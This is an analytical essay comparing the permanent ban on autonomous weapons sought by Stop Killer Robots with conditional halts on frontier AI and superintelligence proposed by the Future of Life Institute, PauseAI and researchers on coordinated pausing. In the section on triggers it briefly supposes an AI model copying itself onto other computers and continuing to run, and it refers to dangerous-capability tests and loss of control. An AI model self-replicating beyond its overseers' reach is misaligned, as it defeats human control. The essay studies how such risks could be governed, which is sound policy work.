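# Banning killer robots outright and halting frontier AI until it is proven safe: two kinds of prohibition compared

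## The two demands and how they differ

Two campaigns each want governments to prohibit a kind of artificial intelligence. The older one opposes autonomous weapons, which it calls "killer robots". Once activated, these weapons use sensor data to select and strike a target without further human approval. The newer campaign opposes the race among companies to build stronger frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its main target is superintelligence, AI that does not yet exist and would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

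Campaigners against killer robots want a permanent ban, while most campaigners against superintelligence want one that could end if scientists agree that the work can go ahead safely and the public accepts it.

A categorical prohibition is a ban that names no circumstance in which it would end. States could still repeal it, as they can leave most treaties, but the ban itself would not specify when. A conditional moratorium is a halt that stays in force until stated conditions, called lifting conditions, are met. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it falls either on those who want to build a technology or on those who want to stop them. Who carries the burden matters a good deal for new technologies, because evidence is usually scarce at first and that side loses while it stays scarce.

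### The ban on killer robots

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on 23 April 2013. Some of them had already helped to win bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The campaign's founding text, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty as well as national laws. By "fully autonomous" the campaign meant able to select and attack targets without any human intervention, and it wanted the ban in place before such weapons existed.

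The founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a permanent ban. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, described a method of warfare "that should never be allowed to come into existence". Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2013), the coalition's first coordinator, said that such robots "should never be built". A month later, when a UN expert proposed a moratorium, the coalition welcomed it only as a first step. The headline of its press release, *UN* (2013), included the words "permanent ban".

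The founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave several kinds of reasons for a ban. Williams said that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line", an objection that applies however well the machines perform. But the campaign also argued that robots would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh whether an attack is proportionate, which is at least partly a claim about what machines can do. It warned that nobody would know whether to hold the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer responsible for a wrongful death. It also expected an arms race and feared that governments would go to war more readily once fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. The founders did not say which of these reasons the ban depends on.

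The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has more than 300 member organisations, and its demand has changed. Its stated aim in *About Us* is a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. Its policy starts from a wide class that includes every system that applies force to a target based on sensor inputs rather than an immediate human command. A person activates the system, and for some time afterwards sensor processing determines exactly what it hits, where and when. The treaty would do three things within that class.

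- It would ban systems that do not allow meaningful human control, the campaign's standard under which a person understands the weapon and its setting well enough to foresee and answer for its effects. One example is a weapon whose area or time of operation nobody can limit. Another is a weapon whose type of target could change in mid-operation without human approval.
- It would ban systems that target people, "even when used with human control". The argument here is that a machine which processes people through sensors reduces them to objects, and that this dehumanises soldiers as much as civilians.
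- It would regulate all the rest through "positive obligations", rules on design, development and use which ensure that users understand both the weapon and the place where they might use it.

Under this scheme, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could probably stay in service, as long as its crew could limit where and for how long it operates and knew what it would do. A drone that searches for and attacks people would be banned, however well its operators understood it.

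The present policy is still a categorical prohibition, and its regulatory part is not the kind of condition that the superintelligence campaigners have in mind. An engineer could redesign a weapon so that its operator can confine it to one area for one hour, and the weapon might then fall outside the first prohibition. That prohibition would still apply to every other weapon for as long as the treaty lasted. A weapon covered by the second prohibition could escape it only by being redesigned so that it does not target people. The present policy defines what is banned more carefully than the 2013 version did, and it regulates weapons that fall outside the ban.

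### The halt on frontier AI

The best-known early demand to stop frontier AI was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

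That letter contains two ideas about how a halt should end. The first is a time limit of six months, perhaps longer. The second is a condition: the signatories wrote that developers should hold off on powerful systems until "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that people can manage the dangers. They did not connect the two, so a reader cannot tell whether the pause was meant to continue if the protocols were not ready after six months. In the *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and presented the pause as a way to channel political will towards them. In the terms used here, the letter called for a timed pause and only outlined a conditional moratorium.

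The halt would have taken effect at once, but only for the "very small pool of actors" the Institute believed could train models more powerful than GPT-4. The Institute exempted other AI research and every product already on the market. It suggested using a threshold on the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models met that description.

The second text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, was published in October 2025 and, unlike the first, set no time limit. Its one operative sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", "not lifted before" two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would therefore remain if every scientist in the field declared the problem solved but the public still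 objected, or if the public were eager but scientists were divided.

The Statement asks for less than the 2023 letter in one way and for more in another. It leaves ordinary AI alone. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, who signed it, reads it as no call to pause at present: it would stop only work with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. But once it did apply, it could apply for decades, since no date would end it. How close to superintelligence a project may come before the prohibition covers it, the Statement leaves open. Even the definition has wobbled. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch press release, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, has "most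 cognitive tasks", a bar that developers would reach sooner. (The Institute's site now dates that release to March 2026. The Statement itself is older: Alvy (2025), in *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, was already poking fun at it on 24 October 2025.)

Its supporters do not agree on what to call it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The AI Safety Newsletter, from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called it a "superintelligence moratorium" in a heading. The newsletter is right by the definition above, because the halt lasts until stated conditions hold. Russell does have a point about the burden of proof. A drug company must finish its trials before it sells a pill, and nobody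 calls that a moratorium. But his description fits only the first of the two conditions. The second, public buy-in, is not a safety measure, and a developer could lack it even with a flawless safety case.

The signatories quoted by Hardin also disagree about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, describes what the field must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need to reach for" it, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral and completely unnecessary. Someone who wants a permanent ban can still sign a call for a conditional one, but it is much harder to imagine Bengio, given his statement, signing a call for a permanent ban.

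### Side by side

| | Stop Killer Robots, present policy | Future of Life Institute, letter of 2023 | Future of Life Institute, Statement of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | Autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and all that target people | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Ground | Machines should not decide whom to kill; sensors reduce people to objects | A race to build systems that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control | Dangers from lost livelihoods and freedoms up to human extinction |
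| How long | For good | At least six months | No fixed term |
| Who must prove what | No proof would reopen the ban; users of permitted weapons must understand them | Laboratories and outside experts: safety beyond a reasonable doubt | In effect, those who want to build: safety, to scientists' satisfaction, and public support |
| What would end it | Nothing named | The passage of time and, by implication, audited protocols | Both lifting conditions together |

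The second and third rows are linked because the reason for a ban affects whether it should have an end condition. If it is wrong in itself for a machine to pick out a human being to kill, later evidence about the machine's accuracy does not change that, and there is no reason to write an end into the ban. A ban based on danger loses its purpose once the danger has passed, so its drafters ought to say how that would be judged. Neither campaign fits this division exactly. The 2013 list of reasons contains predictions about technology that could turn out false. The preamble to the Statement mentions dignity alongside extinction, and the demand for public buy-in rests on consent more than on risk. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Institute, complained at the launch that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

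The two kinds of demand also come from some of the same people. The Future of Life Institute has also supported arms control for autonomous weapons at the UN, and it has asked for halts on AI with no stated end. In September 2026 Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, urged every country to license AI companies and require them to guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, before development and again before release. That puts the burden of proof on the builder, much as the 2025 text does. The same list includes a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, with no condition for lifting it.

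The practical difference is greatest in the fourth row. If an arms manufacturer had trial data showing that its drone, sent to attack enemy soldiers, kills fewer civilians than human troops do, the data would make no difference under the treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants. Under the Statement, however, the prohibition on superintelligence stays until there is evidence of that sort and scientists agree about it.

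These burdens of proof would apply only once a ban was in force. Until then, the burden is on campaigners, who have to persuade governments to act. Armies and companies can mostly carry on without showing anyone that what they are doing is safe or right.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Neither subject has a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decide by consensus, agreed in November only to keep talking about autonomous weapons until 2028. Campaigners say that armed forces have already tested or used these weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes a press release in which Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that the technology "is being deployed on the battlefield".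 If so, the word "pre-emptive" in the 2013 call is out of date, because a ban agreed now would have to take weapons away from armies that already have them.

Governments have so far only issued declarations on superintelligence. By Aguirre's count, 22 countries adopted a declaration in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

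Companies, meanwhile, name superintelligence as their goal. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects people to be using it "in the next few years" and wants everyone to have it. Mion (2026) covered the essay in August in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

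According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman also want laboratories to agree on a series of capability thresholds, and to pass each one only after showing that enough safeguards are in place. The plan somewhat resembles the 2025 Statement, since it sets a condition and puts the burden of proof on the builder. But the Statement would stop work on superintelligence until its conditions hold, while OpenAI's plan would let work continue until it reaches a threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that went past it.

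## Whether the objection to killer robots is unconditional

The choice between banning a technology for good and halting it on conditions came up over killer robots ten years before anyone circulated a letter about pausing frontier AI. In April 2013, days after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched, the UN published a report by Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for its Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) asked every state to declare a moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of autonomous weapons. The moratoria would last until states had agreed on an international framework for the weapons' future. Heyns wanted a panel of experts in law, robotics, ethics and military operations to propose the framework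 within a year.

Heyns wanted the halt early because, although little is known about a weapon's risks before it is built, it may be too late to control the weapon once armies own it and companies profit from it. He also put the burden of proof on whoever wished to deploy an autonomous weapon, who would have to show that a specific use, in particular circumstances, should go ahead.

Under his proposal, the moratorium would last until states reached an agreement, but he did not say what they should agree on. They could have ended it with a treaty that banned the weapons permanently or one that allowed them under rules, so people who wanted opposite outcomes could both support it. In *UN report on lethal autonomous robotics*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged all countries to adopt the moratorium, which it saw as a step towards a permanent ban.

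About two dozen states discussed the proposed moratorium at the Human Rights Council on 30 May. Wareham (2013), the campaign's coordinator, reports in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* that Pakistan wanted a ban, Sierra Leone and Cuba backed the moratorium, and Britain alone openly opposed a ban. Some states asked whether a moratorium went far enough. The International Association of Democratic Lawyers, a non-governmental organisation, thought it did not and wanted the weapons outlawed "under any circumstances".

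Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had US Army funding for some of his work, supported the moratorium for nearly the opposite reason. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* called a ban premature because nobody yet knew whether robots could protect civilians better than soldiers do. In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate published two years later, Arkin (2015) took the opposing side and argued that the halt should last at least until people had agreed on what they were regulating and had determined whether the technology could bring humanitarian benefits. If it could not, he was "not averse to a ban".

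Heyns's moratorium is hard to combine with Arkin's. Heyns's list begins with testing, and if that includes field trials, a state that complied could not gather much of the evidence Arkin was waiting for. It would have to rely on simulations, as Arkin's laboratory had when it tried out its own prototype.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who opposed the ban, did not think the moratorium was much of a compromise. They pointed out in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that it had many of the same practical problems. Somebody would still have to say where a highly automated weapon ends and an autonomous one begins. The states that joined would probably be those with the least invested in the weapons, and the most worrying actors would defect. These are fair objections to any halt, but they don't settle whether a halt should have an end condition, which depends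 on what is wrong with the weapons.

### A weapon that behaves better than soldiers

If an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war better than any soldier, it would mistake fewer civilians for fighters, judge better whether the harm to bystanders was out of proportion to the military gain, and notice when somebody was trying to surrender. Anyone who would still object to this weapon has an objection that no improvement in its behaviour can meet. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), the political scientists Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka call objections "contingent" if they depend on the present state of the technology and "non-contingent" if they do not.

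Arkin thinks such a weapon is possible. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It could have better sensors than a human and combine information from more sources, and it would feel no anger or fear. Arkin also expects it to avoid interpreting new information to fit existing beliefs, a habit he links to an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. But he has in mind only narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, with robots working alongside soldiers, and in 2013 he expected success "not soon and not easily".

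In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow explains why it would be hard for a robot to identify legitimate targets. It would have to tell a man with a rifle from a man with a folded umbrella, and a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. Judging proportionality also requires understanding the whole military situation, which he could not imagine a computer doing without human-level general intelligence. He made that judgement before the present generation of AI, so it would be a risky basis for a permanent ban, and Sparrow does not use it as one. He concedes that in places with few civilians, such as under the sea or in air combat, robots might already be more reliable than people.

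Supposing that the weapon exists, the main objections come out as follows.

| Objection | Would better behaviour answer it? | What else might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It will mistake civilians for fighters | Yes | Using it only where there are no civilians |
| It will do disproportionate harm | Yes | Leaving that judgement to a commander |
| It will behave unpredictably | Only if tests can show that it will go on behaving well | Excluding weapons that keep learning after their tests |
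| Nobody will answer for wrongful deaths | In part, since there would be fewer of them | Naming the responsible person in advance and recording every strike |
| It will make wars easier to start | No | Political restraints on going to war |
| It treats the people it kills as objects | No | Not using it against people |
| Only a person may decide to kill | No | Having a person approve each strike, so that the weapon is no longer autonomous |

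Whether unpredictability is an unconditional objection depends on how much testing can reveal about a weapon's behavior. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who supports a ban, argues in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that no test of a complex system is exhaustive and that every software repair can change how the system behaves. A weapon that learns on the battlefield would need new tests each time it learned something, which Wallach calls impossible. If he is right, an army could have a weapon that behaves better than its soldiers but be unable to confirm that it does.

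The objection about responsibility could be conditional or unconditional. Heyns thought that a weapon's use would be unlawful if nobody could properly answer for what it does, but he also listed remedies: states could decide in advance who is responsible, fit recording devices, and review the footage of every lethal strike. Someone who wants victims compensated and a person to prosecute might accept these remedies. They would not satisfy someone who thinks it unjust to punish a commander for a choice that the commander neither made nor could foresee.

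The fear of easier wars is hard to classify because it is an objection about consequences, yet a better weapon would not remove it. Heyns noted that even if each war killed fewer people, there might be more wars and more deaths in total. A weapon with an excellent record could make this worse, since a government could more easily defend using it. But Sparrow observes that the same fear applies to drones with human pilots, so it cannot be the reason for singling out autonomy. The case for permanently banning autonomous weapons in particular therefore has to rest on the last two objections in the table.

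### The argument from dignity

Heyns gave the best-known version of the argument, drawing on the philosopher Peter Asaro, a founding member of one of the campaign's organisations. It has roughly four steps.

1. Killing someone, even an enemy soldier in wartime, is acceptable only if a human being decides to do it and takes on the moral cost of that death.
2. A machine cannot decide in this sense. It has no morality, and no life of its own to lose.
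3. When an autonomous weapon picks its target, the machine makes the choice and no human being does.
4. So nobody has made the decision that the killing required, and the death is arbitrary, however accurate the weapon.

Asaro bases the first step partly on the laws of war, which he reads as implicitly requiring a human being to decide on the use of lethal force. Heyns adds that an old treaty on land warfare requires combatants to have a person in command, and that courts around the world avoid trying people in their absence because a grave decision about a person calls for some human contact.

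Heyns considered the question of whether it is wrong in principle to let machines decide whom to kill "overriding". If it is wrong, no level of technical competence can justify the weapons. But he wrote "if", and elsewhere in the report he left room for builders to prove that particular uses should go ahead. Nobody could supply that proof if the argument from dignity were sound. His proposal for a moratorium makes most sense if he took the argument seriously but had not made up his mind about it, since a moratorium keeps the weapons out of service while people work out whether they are wrong in themselves.

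Critics dispute the first step by pointing to how soldiers actually kill. A frightened nineteen-year-old who fires at a moving shape has not deliberated about anyone's humanity. Arkin, who has studied the record of battlefield atrocities, calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". Other critics, summarised by Rosendorf and colleagues, say that victims may not care whether a person or a machine kills them, and that "dignity" is too vague to support a law. Heyns answered the point about soldiers by saying that people in war can sink very low but can also show mercy that no rule demands, while a machine built to meet the minimum standard will never exceed it. This seems right about mercy, but it helps only if mercy is common enough to outweigh the atrocities, which is an empirical question.

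Sparrow's doubts are about the third step. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, so that whatever we do to him expresses an attitude towards him. If the robot does the killing, that relationship is missing. But Sparrow says that unless the robot is itself a moral agent, we could equally well call it a tool, and then the killer is the officer who launches it. That officer does not know exactly who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates, and the laws of war have not rejected cruise missiles for that reason.

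Sparrow does not think this settles the matter. The more a weapon's makers praise it for making complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out the officer's intentions. Still, he suspects that at least some of the autonomous weapons then in early development were just tools, so he looks for an argument that applies even to them.

Sparrow bases the objection on social convention. Soldiers must not mutilate dead enemies, although a corpse feels nothing, because mutilation expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation depends partly on what people at the time take an act to mean. Similarly, Sparrow argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows deep disrespect for that person's life, and that this shared feeling helps make it disrespectful. He admits that this leaves the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but thinks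 it strong enough to justify a treaty that treats the weapons as evil in themselves. On this view, the complaint that a ban is premature has little force, because any use of the weapons is wrong, which can be judged without trial data.

Sparrow's defense of the objection makes it depend on circumstances. Better weapons cannot answer it, but a change in public feeling could. If people came to see an autonomous weapon as the considerate choice, as they might see a precise bomb compared with a crude one, sending it would stop expressing contempt, and Sparrow's reason for the ban would no longer hold.

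Wallach also wants to class some autonomous weapons, those for offensive use, as wrong in themselves, a category in which just war theorists place rape and biological weapons. He argues that such machines lack empathy and that nobody can hold them responsible. He also argues that they cannot discriminate between targets or judge proportionality, but the imaginary weapon can do both. He would keep defensive systems that shoot down unmanned missiles legal. He says later advances might justify other exceptions, for weapons that protect refugees or hunt unmanned submarines, but whoever asked for one would have to ensure that the weapon was controllable and that someone would answer for its use. He also accepts that robots might one day become moral agents, and that people could then debate whether they were still machines. Wallach's scheme is a ban with a procedure for granting exceptions, and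 for some kinds of weapon it would work much like a conditional moratorium.

The hardest reply to the argument from dignity is that a ban might kill civilians, if soldiers would shoot people whom robots would have spared. Arkin thinks that armies might then be morally obliged to use robots, and he reminds Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's founders, that it once took the same view of precision-guided bombs in cities. Anderson and Waxman, in The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, accept that nobody can say how large the gains would be, but they consider it morally wrong not to seek them and "especially pernicious" to ban the research before anyone knows.

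Sparrow answers that the number of civilians killed is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemies cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. We are entitled to expect perfect compliance from people, who have the power to comply, even though they seldom do. This is a good reply to the soldier's excuse, but it is harder to accept when we consider the third civilian, who would be alive if the army had used the better weapon.

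A more practical answer is that armies could get much of the benefit without autonomy. Software that can tell civilians from fighters could warn a soldier against firing, and Arkin himself welcomes research on such advisory systems. They would not help where radio links fail or where combat moves too fast for human reactions, which Sparrow counts among the main military reasons for wanting autonomy. So the ban would probably lead to fewer deaths than Arkin fears, but anyone who defends it on grounds of dignity has to accept that it may lead to some. Someone who hesitates to accept this, or asks how many, has a strong objection but not an unconditional one.

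### What the public objects to

Campaigners cite opinion polls because the laws of war refer to the "public conscience". Sparrow's argument gives another reason to look at the polls, because he holds that public revulsion is part of what makes the weapons wrong.

In December 2020 an Ipsos poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked people in 28 countries about autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), 62 per cent opposed their use, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure. Rosendorf and colleagues report that about 66 per cent of the opponents agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line", and about 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable. An earlier survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found about 55 per cent opposed. She recalled in Duck of Minerva's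 *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that a majority of military personnel were also opposed.

But a question about killer robots in general does not separate people who reject them on principle from people who think they will malfunction. It may also pick up a dislike of all weapons. To distinguish these views, a researcher has to vary the facts and see who changes their mind. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added scenarios. Opposition weakened substantially when he described autonomous weapons as more militarily useful than the alternatives. Carpenter objected in print to his conclusions about the public conscience, but his result does show that many people who oppose the weapons when asked without context answer differently once they hear what the weapons are for.

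The experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues comes closest to the test of the better-behaved weapon. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force has found a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander must choose between a drone with a remote human pilot and one that picks its own target. The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups and asked each person which drone the commander should use.

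- The control group learned nothing about how accurate the drones were.
- A second group learned that past operations showed an equal risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.
- A third group learned the same, and also that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians.
- A fourth group learned that the risk was modestly higher with the human pilot.
- A fifth group learned that it was much higher with the human pilot.

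In the control group, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds of their choosing it by 2.0 (the odds are the share who chose the drone divided by the share who did not). Telling them that the human pilot was modestly more likely to hit civilians multiplied the odds by another 10.2. Starting from 7 per cent, those ratios imply that about 13 per cent chose the drone when the risks were equal and about 61 per cent when it was somewhat safer. The promise that officers would be accountable made no significant difference.

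A separate survey of 300 Americans helps to explain the low starting point. On average, respondents guessed that the risk of hitting the wrong people was about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Much of the initial aversion therefore probably came from a belief that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. Other concerns also contributed, because respondents who guessed that the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone.

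Making the autonomous drone much safer, instead of somewhat safer, raised the odds of choosing it by a factor of only 1.24, which was not statistically significant. By the same calculation, about a third of the participants still wanted the human pilot, even though they had been told that the pilot was far more likely to kill civilians. Some of them may not have believed the figures, but their preference hardly changed with the weapon's performance, as we would expect if their objection were unconditional. In the control group, one participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

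The researchers also tried to measure concern for dignity directly. A month later they asked 836 of the same people whether even terrorists deserve dignified treatment, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and what they thought of a machine that carries out executions. Those who scored higher were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, yet many of them seem to have set the concern aside when the human pilot was the more dangerous option. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a human-piloted one, while 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. People who object on principle seem to express the objection as a rule about who may kill, rather than in terms of dignity, a word philosophers use more.

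Someone might pick the safer of two drones for one raid and still want a treaty against the whole class, just as a person can prefer a quick execution to a slow one and oppose the death penalty. The drone experiment was also limited to insurgent targets and American participants. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, joined by Anja Dahlmann, later tested people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of error moved opinion in similar ways in all four countries, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

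People do not seem to think of Arkin's argument unprompted. In an analysis of the reasons 1,000 Americans gave for their views, published by the political science site Good Authority, supporters of autonomous weapons mostly hoped to save American lives and rarely mentioned foreign civilians. Yet in the drone experiment, a sentence or two about civilians changed most people's choice. The revulsion that Sparrow relies on is therefore real but, for a majority, fairly shallow. If autonomous weapons built up a good record and the public heard about it, his convention might not last. For a similar reason, Rosendorf and colleagues advise campaigners to combine the argument about error with the moral one, since better technology could weaken the first.

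### The campaign's two prohibitions

Stop Killer Robots wants two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those without meaningful human control. The two bans would apply differently to the hypothetical weapon that outperforms every soldier.

The campaign would ban a robot that targets people, however good its record. Its complaint that sensors reduce people to objects goes a little further than Heyns, who worried that nobody makes the decision to kill. Sparrow could reply that the commander makes it. The campaign can grant this for the sake of argument, because it would ban the weapon "even when used with human control". Its position is then close to Sparrow's final one, that the commander is the killer and the robot is a disrespectful way of killing. Like Sparrow, the campaign must then explain why this way of killing is disrespectful if most people, once they know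 the risks, would choose it.

The ban on weapons without meaningful human control is harder to classify. Suppose a weapon roams for weeks over an area nobody can limit, learning as it goes, and makes better choices than any soldier would. The campaign would still prohibit it, because its users would lack meaningful control over it however well it behaved. It would fall outside the ban only if it were redesigned to give them that control.

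Whether this prohibition rests on principle depends on why human control matters. The campaign says that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects to make "real moral and legal judgements". If the purpose of those judgements is to prevent wrongful deaths, there is no reason to insist on human control over a weapon that prevents more of them without it. There is still a reason if what matters is that a human makes the judgement. The campaign has never had to choose between these positions, because nobody has yet shown it a weapon that prevents more wrongful deaths without human control.

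Its policy is also narrower than the argument from dignity. An autonomous anti-tank weapon appears to fall outside the ban on targeting people, since its sensors are set to detect vehicles, and with enough human control it could be legal under the treaty. But it would still kill the crew without anyone having decided on those particular deaths, and by Heyns's reasoning they would be as arbitrary as the death of a foot soldier targeted by an autonomous weapon. A campaign that applied his argument without exceptions would have to call for a ban on the anti-tank weapon too.

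## How a prohibition "until proven safe" works

If killer robots are wrong in principle, a ban on them doesn't need a condition for lifting it. Most campaigners against superintelligence object to its dangers instead, so they have to decide when a halt should start and what should end it.

### Dates, lifting conditions and triggers

The simplest halt lasts for a fixed period. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter proposed six months, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has since proposed a shorter fixed wait between powerful models. Nobody has to judge whether anything has become safe before such a halt ends. But a laboratory can use the time to buy chips and plan its next training run, then resume work without having improved safety.

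Some halts, such as Heyns's moratorium on autonomous weapons, end only when a condition is met, so a laboratory can't simply wait them out. But somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met, and it may never be.

Under a trigger condition, work continues until there is evidence of danger. For example, governments might agree to stop training everywhere once a test shows that a model can copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. The trigger determines only when the halt begins, so the drafters still need to set an end date or a condition for lifting it.

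The 2025 Statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus and public buy-in, but no date or trigger. The wording "not lifted before" makes these conditions necessary but not sufficient. Similarly, a law that nobody may drive before the age of seventeen does not entitle every seventeen-year-old to drive, because they still have to pass a test. Governments could keep the prohibition after both conditions were met, perhaps because they feared mass unemployment, without breaching the text. In the launch press release, Hardin wrote "until" instead, which most readers would take to mean that the prohibition ends once the conditions are met.

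The outcome can also depend on the default rule, which applies when the parties disagree about whether a condition is met. Suppose two countries halt AI development until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. Ten years later, 70 out of 100 experts think it is. One government calls that a consensus and the other does not. If the treaty keeps the halt in place unless both governments vote to end it, the halt continues. If the treaty expires after ten years unless both vote to renew it, the halt ends. A government that is behind in the technology can therefore prolong the halt under the first rule by refusing to be convinced, and one that is ahead can end it under the second by refusing to renew.

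The Statement has no explicit default rule, but its wording fits the first kind better, because scientists who are still arguing about whether they have reached a consensus probably haven't reached one.

### Proposals from a conditional pause to a permanent ban

In its *Theory of Change*, the activist group PauseAI calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Its fuller proposal (PauseAI, 2024) is a treaty, signed by all UN member states, that would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers could guarantee their safety. The treaty would cover any general model that had more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or that its developers expected to be more capable than GPT-4.

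The group is less settled about what would end the halt. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* gives the condition as "a good enough consensus" in one place and "provably safe AI" in another. Scientists might broadly agree that a method works decades before anyone has a proof, if a proof is possible at all. PauseAI also accepts that nobody may ever solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. In that case, it would keep the halt in place permanently.

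Still, PauseAI sees the condition as a protection against stopping for too long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the first to warn about superintelligence, has worried that fear might one day make all AI development taboo, so that people never get its benefits. The group answers that campaigners can reduce this risk by stating clearly in advance when development should resume.

A halt can also block the research needed to lift it, as Heyns's moratorium might have done by stopping field trials. To deal with this, PauseAI would let an international agency approve particular training runs, which makes its "pause" partly a licensing scheme. Researchers could then learn from larger systems whose safety they could assure.

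*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it and would tell other developers, who would stop work on similar models. They would all investigate, add safeguards and resume only when they reached a safety threshold. The paper suggests making this threshold stricter than the danger threshold that set off the pause, so that a developer could not restart merely by bringing a model's score back to just under the latter.

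They did not say where either threshold should be, or how alike two models must be to count as similar. They described four versions of the scheme, which differ in who decides whether to resume: each developer separately, the developers together, a shared auditor or a regulator. They thought the shared auditor was the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed with the basic principle that laboratories should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The treaty described in *new ai safety treaty paper out* has a similar trigger, since a network of national AI safety institutes could stop development if audits found unacceptable risks.

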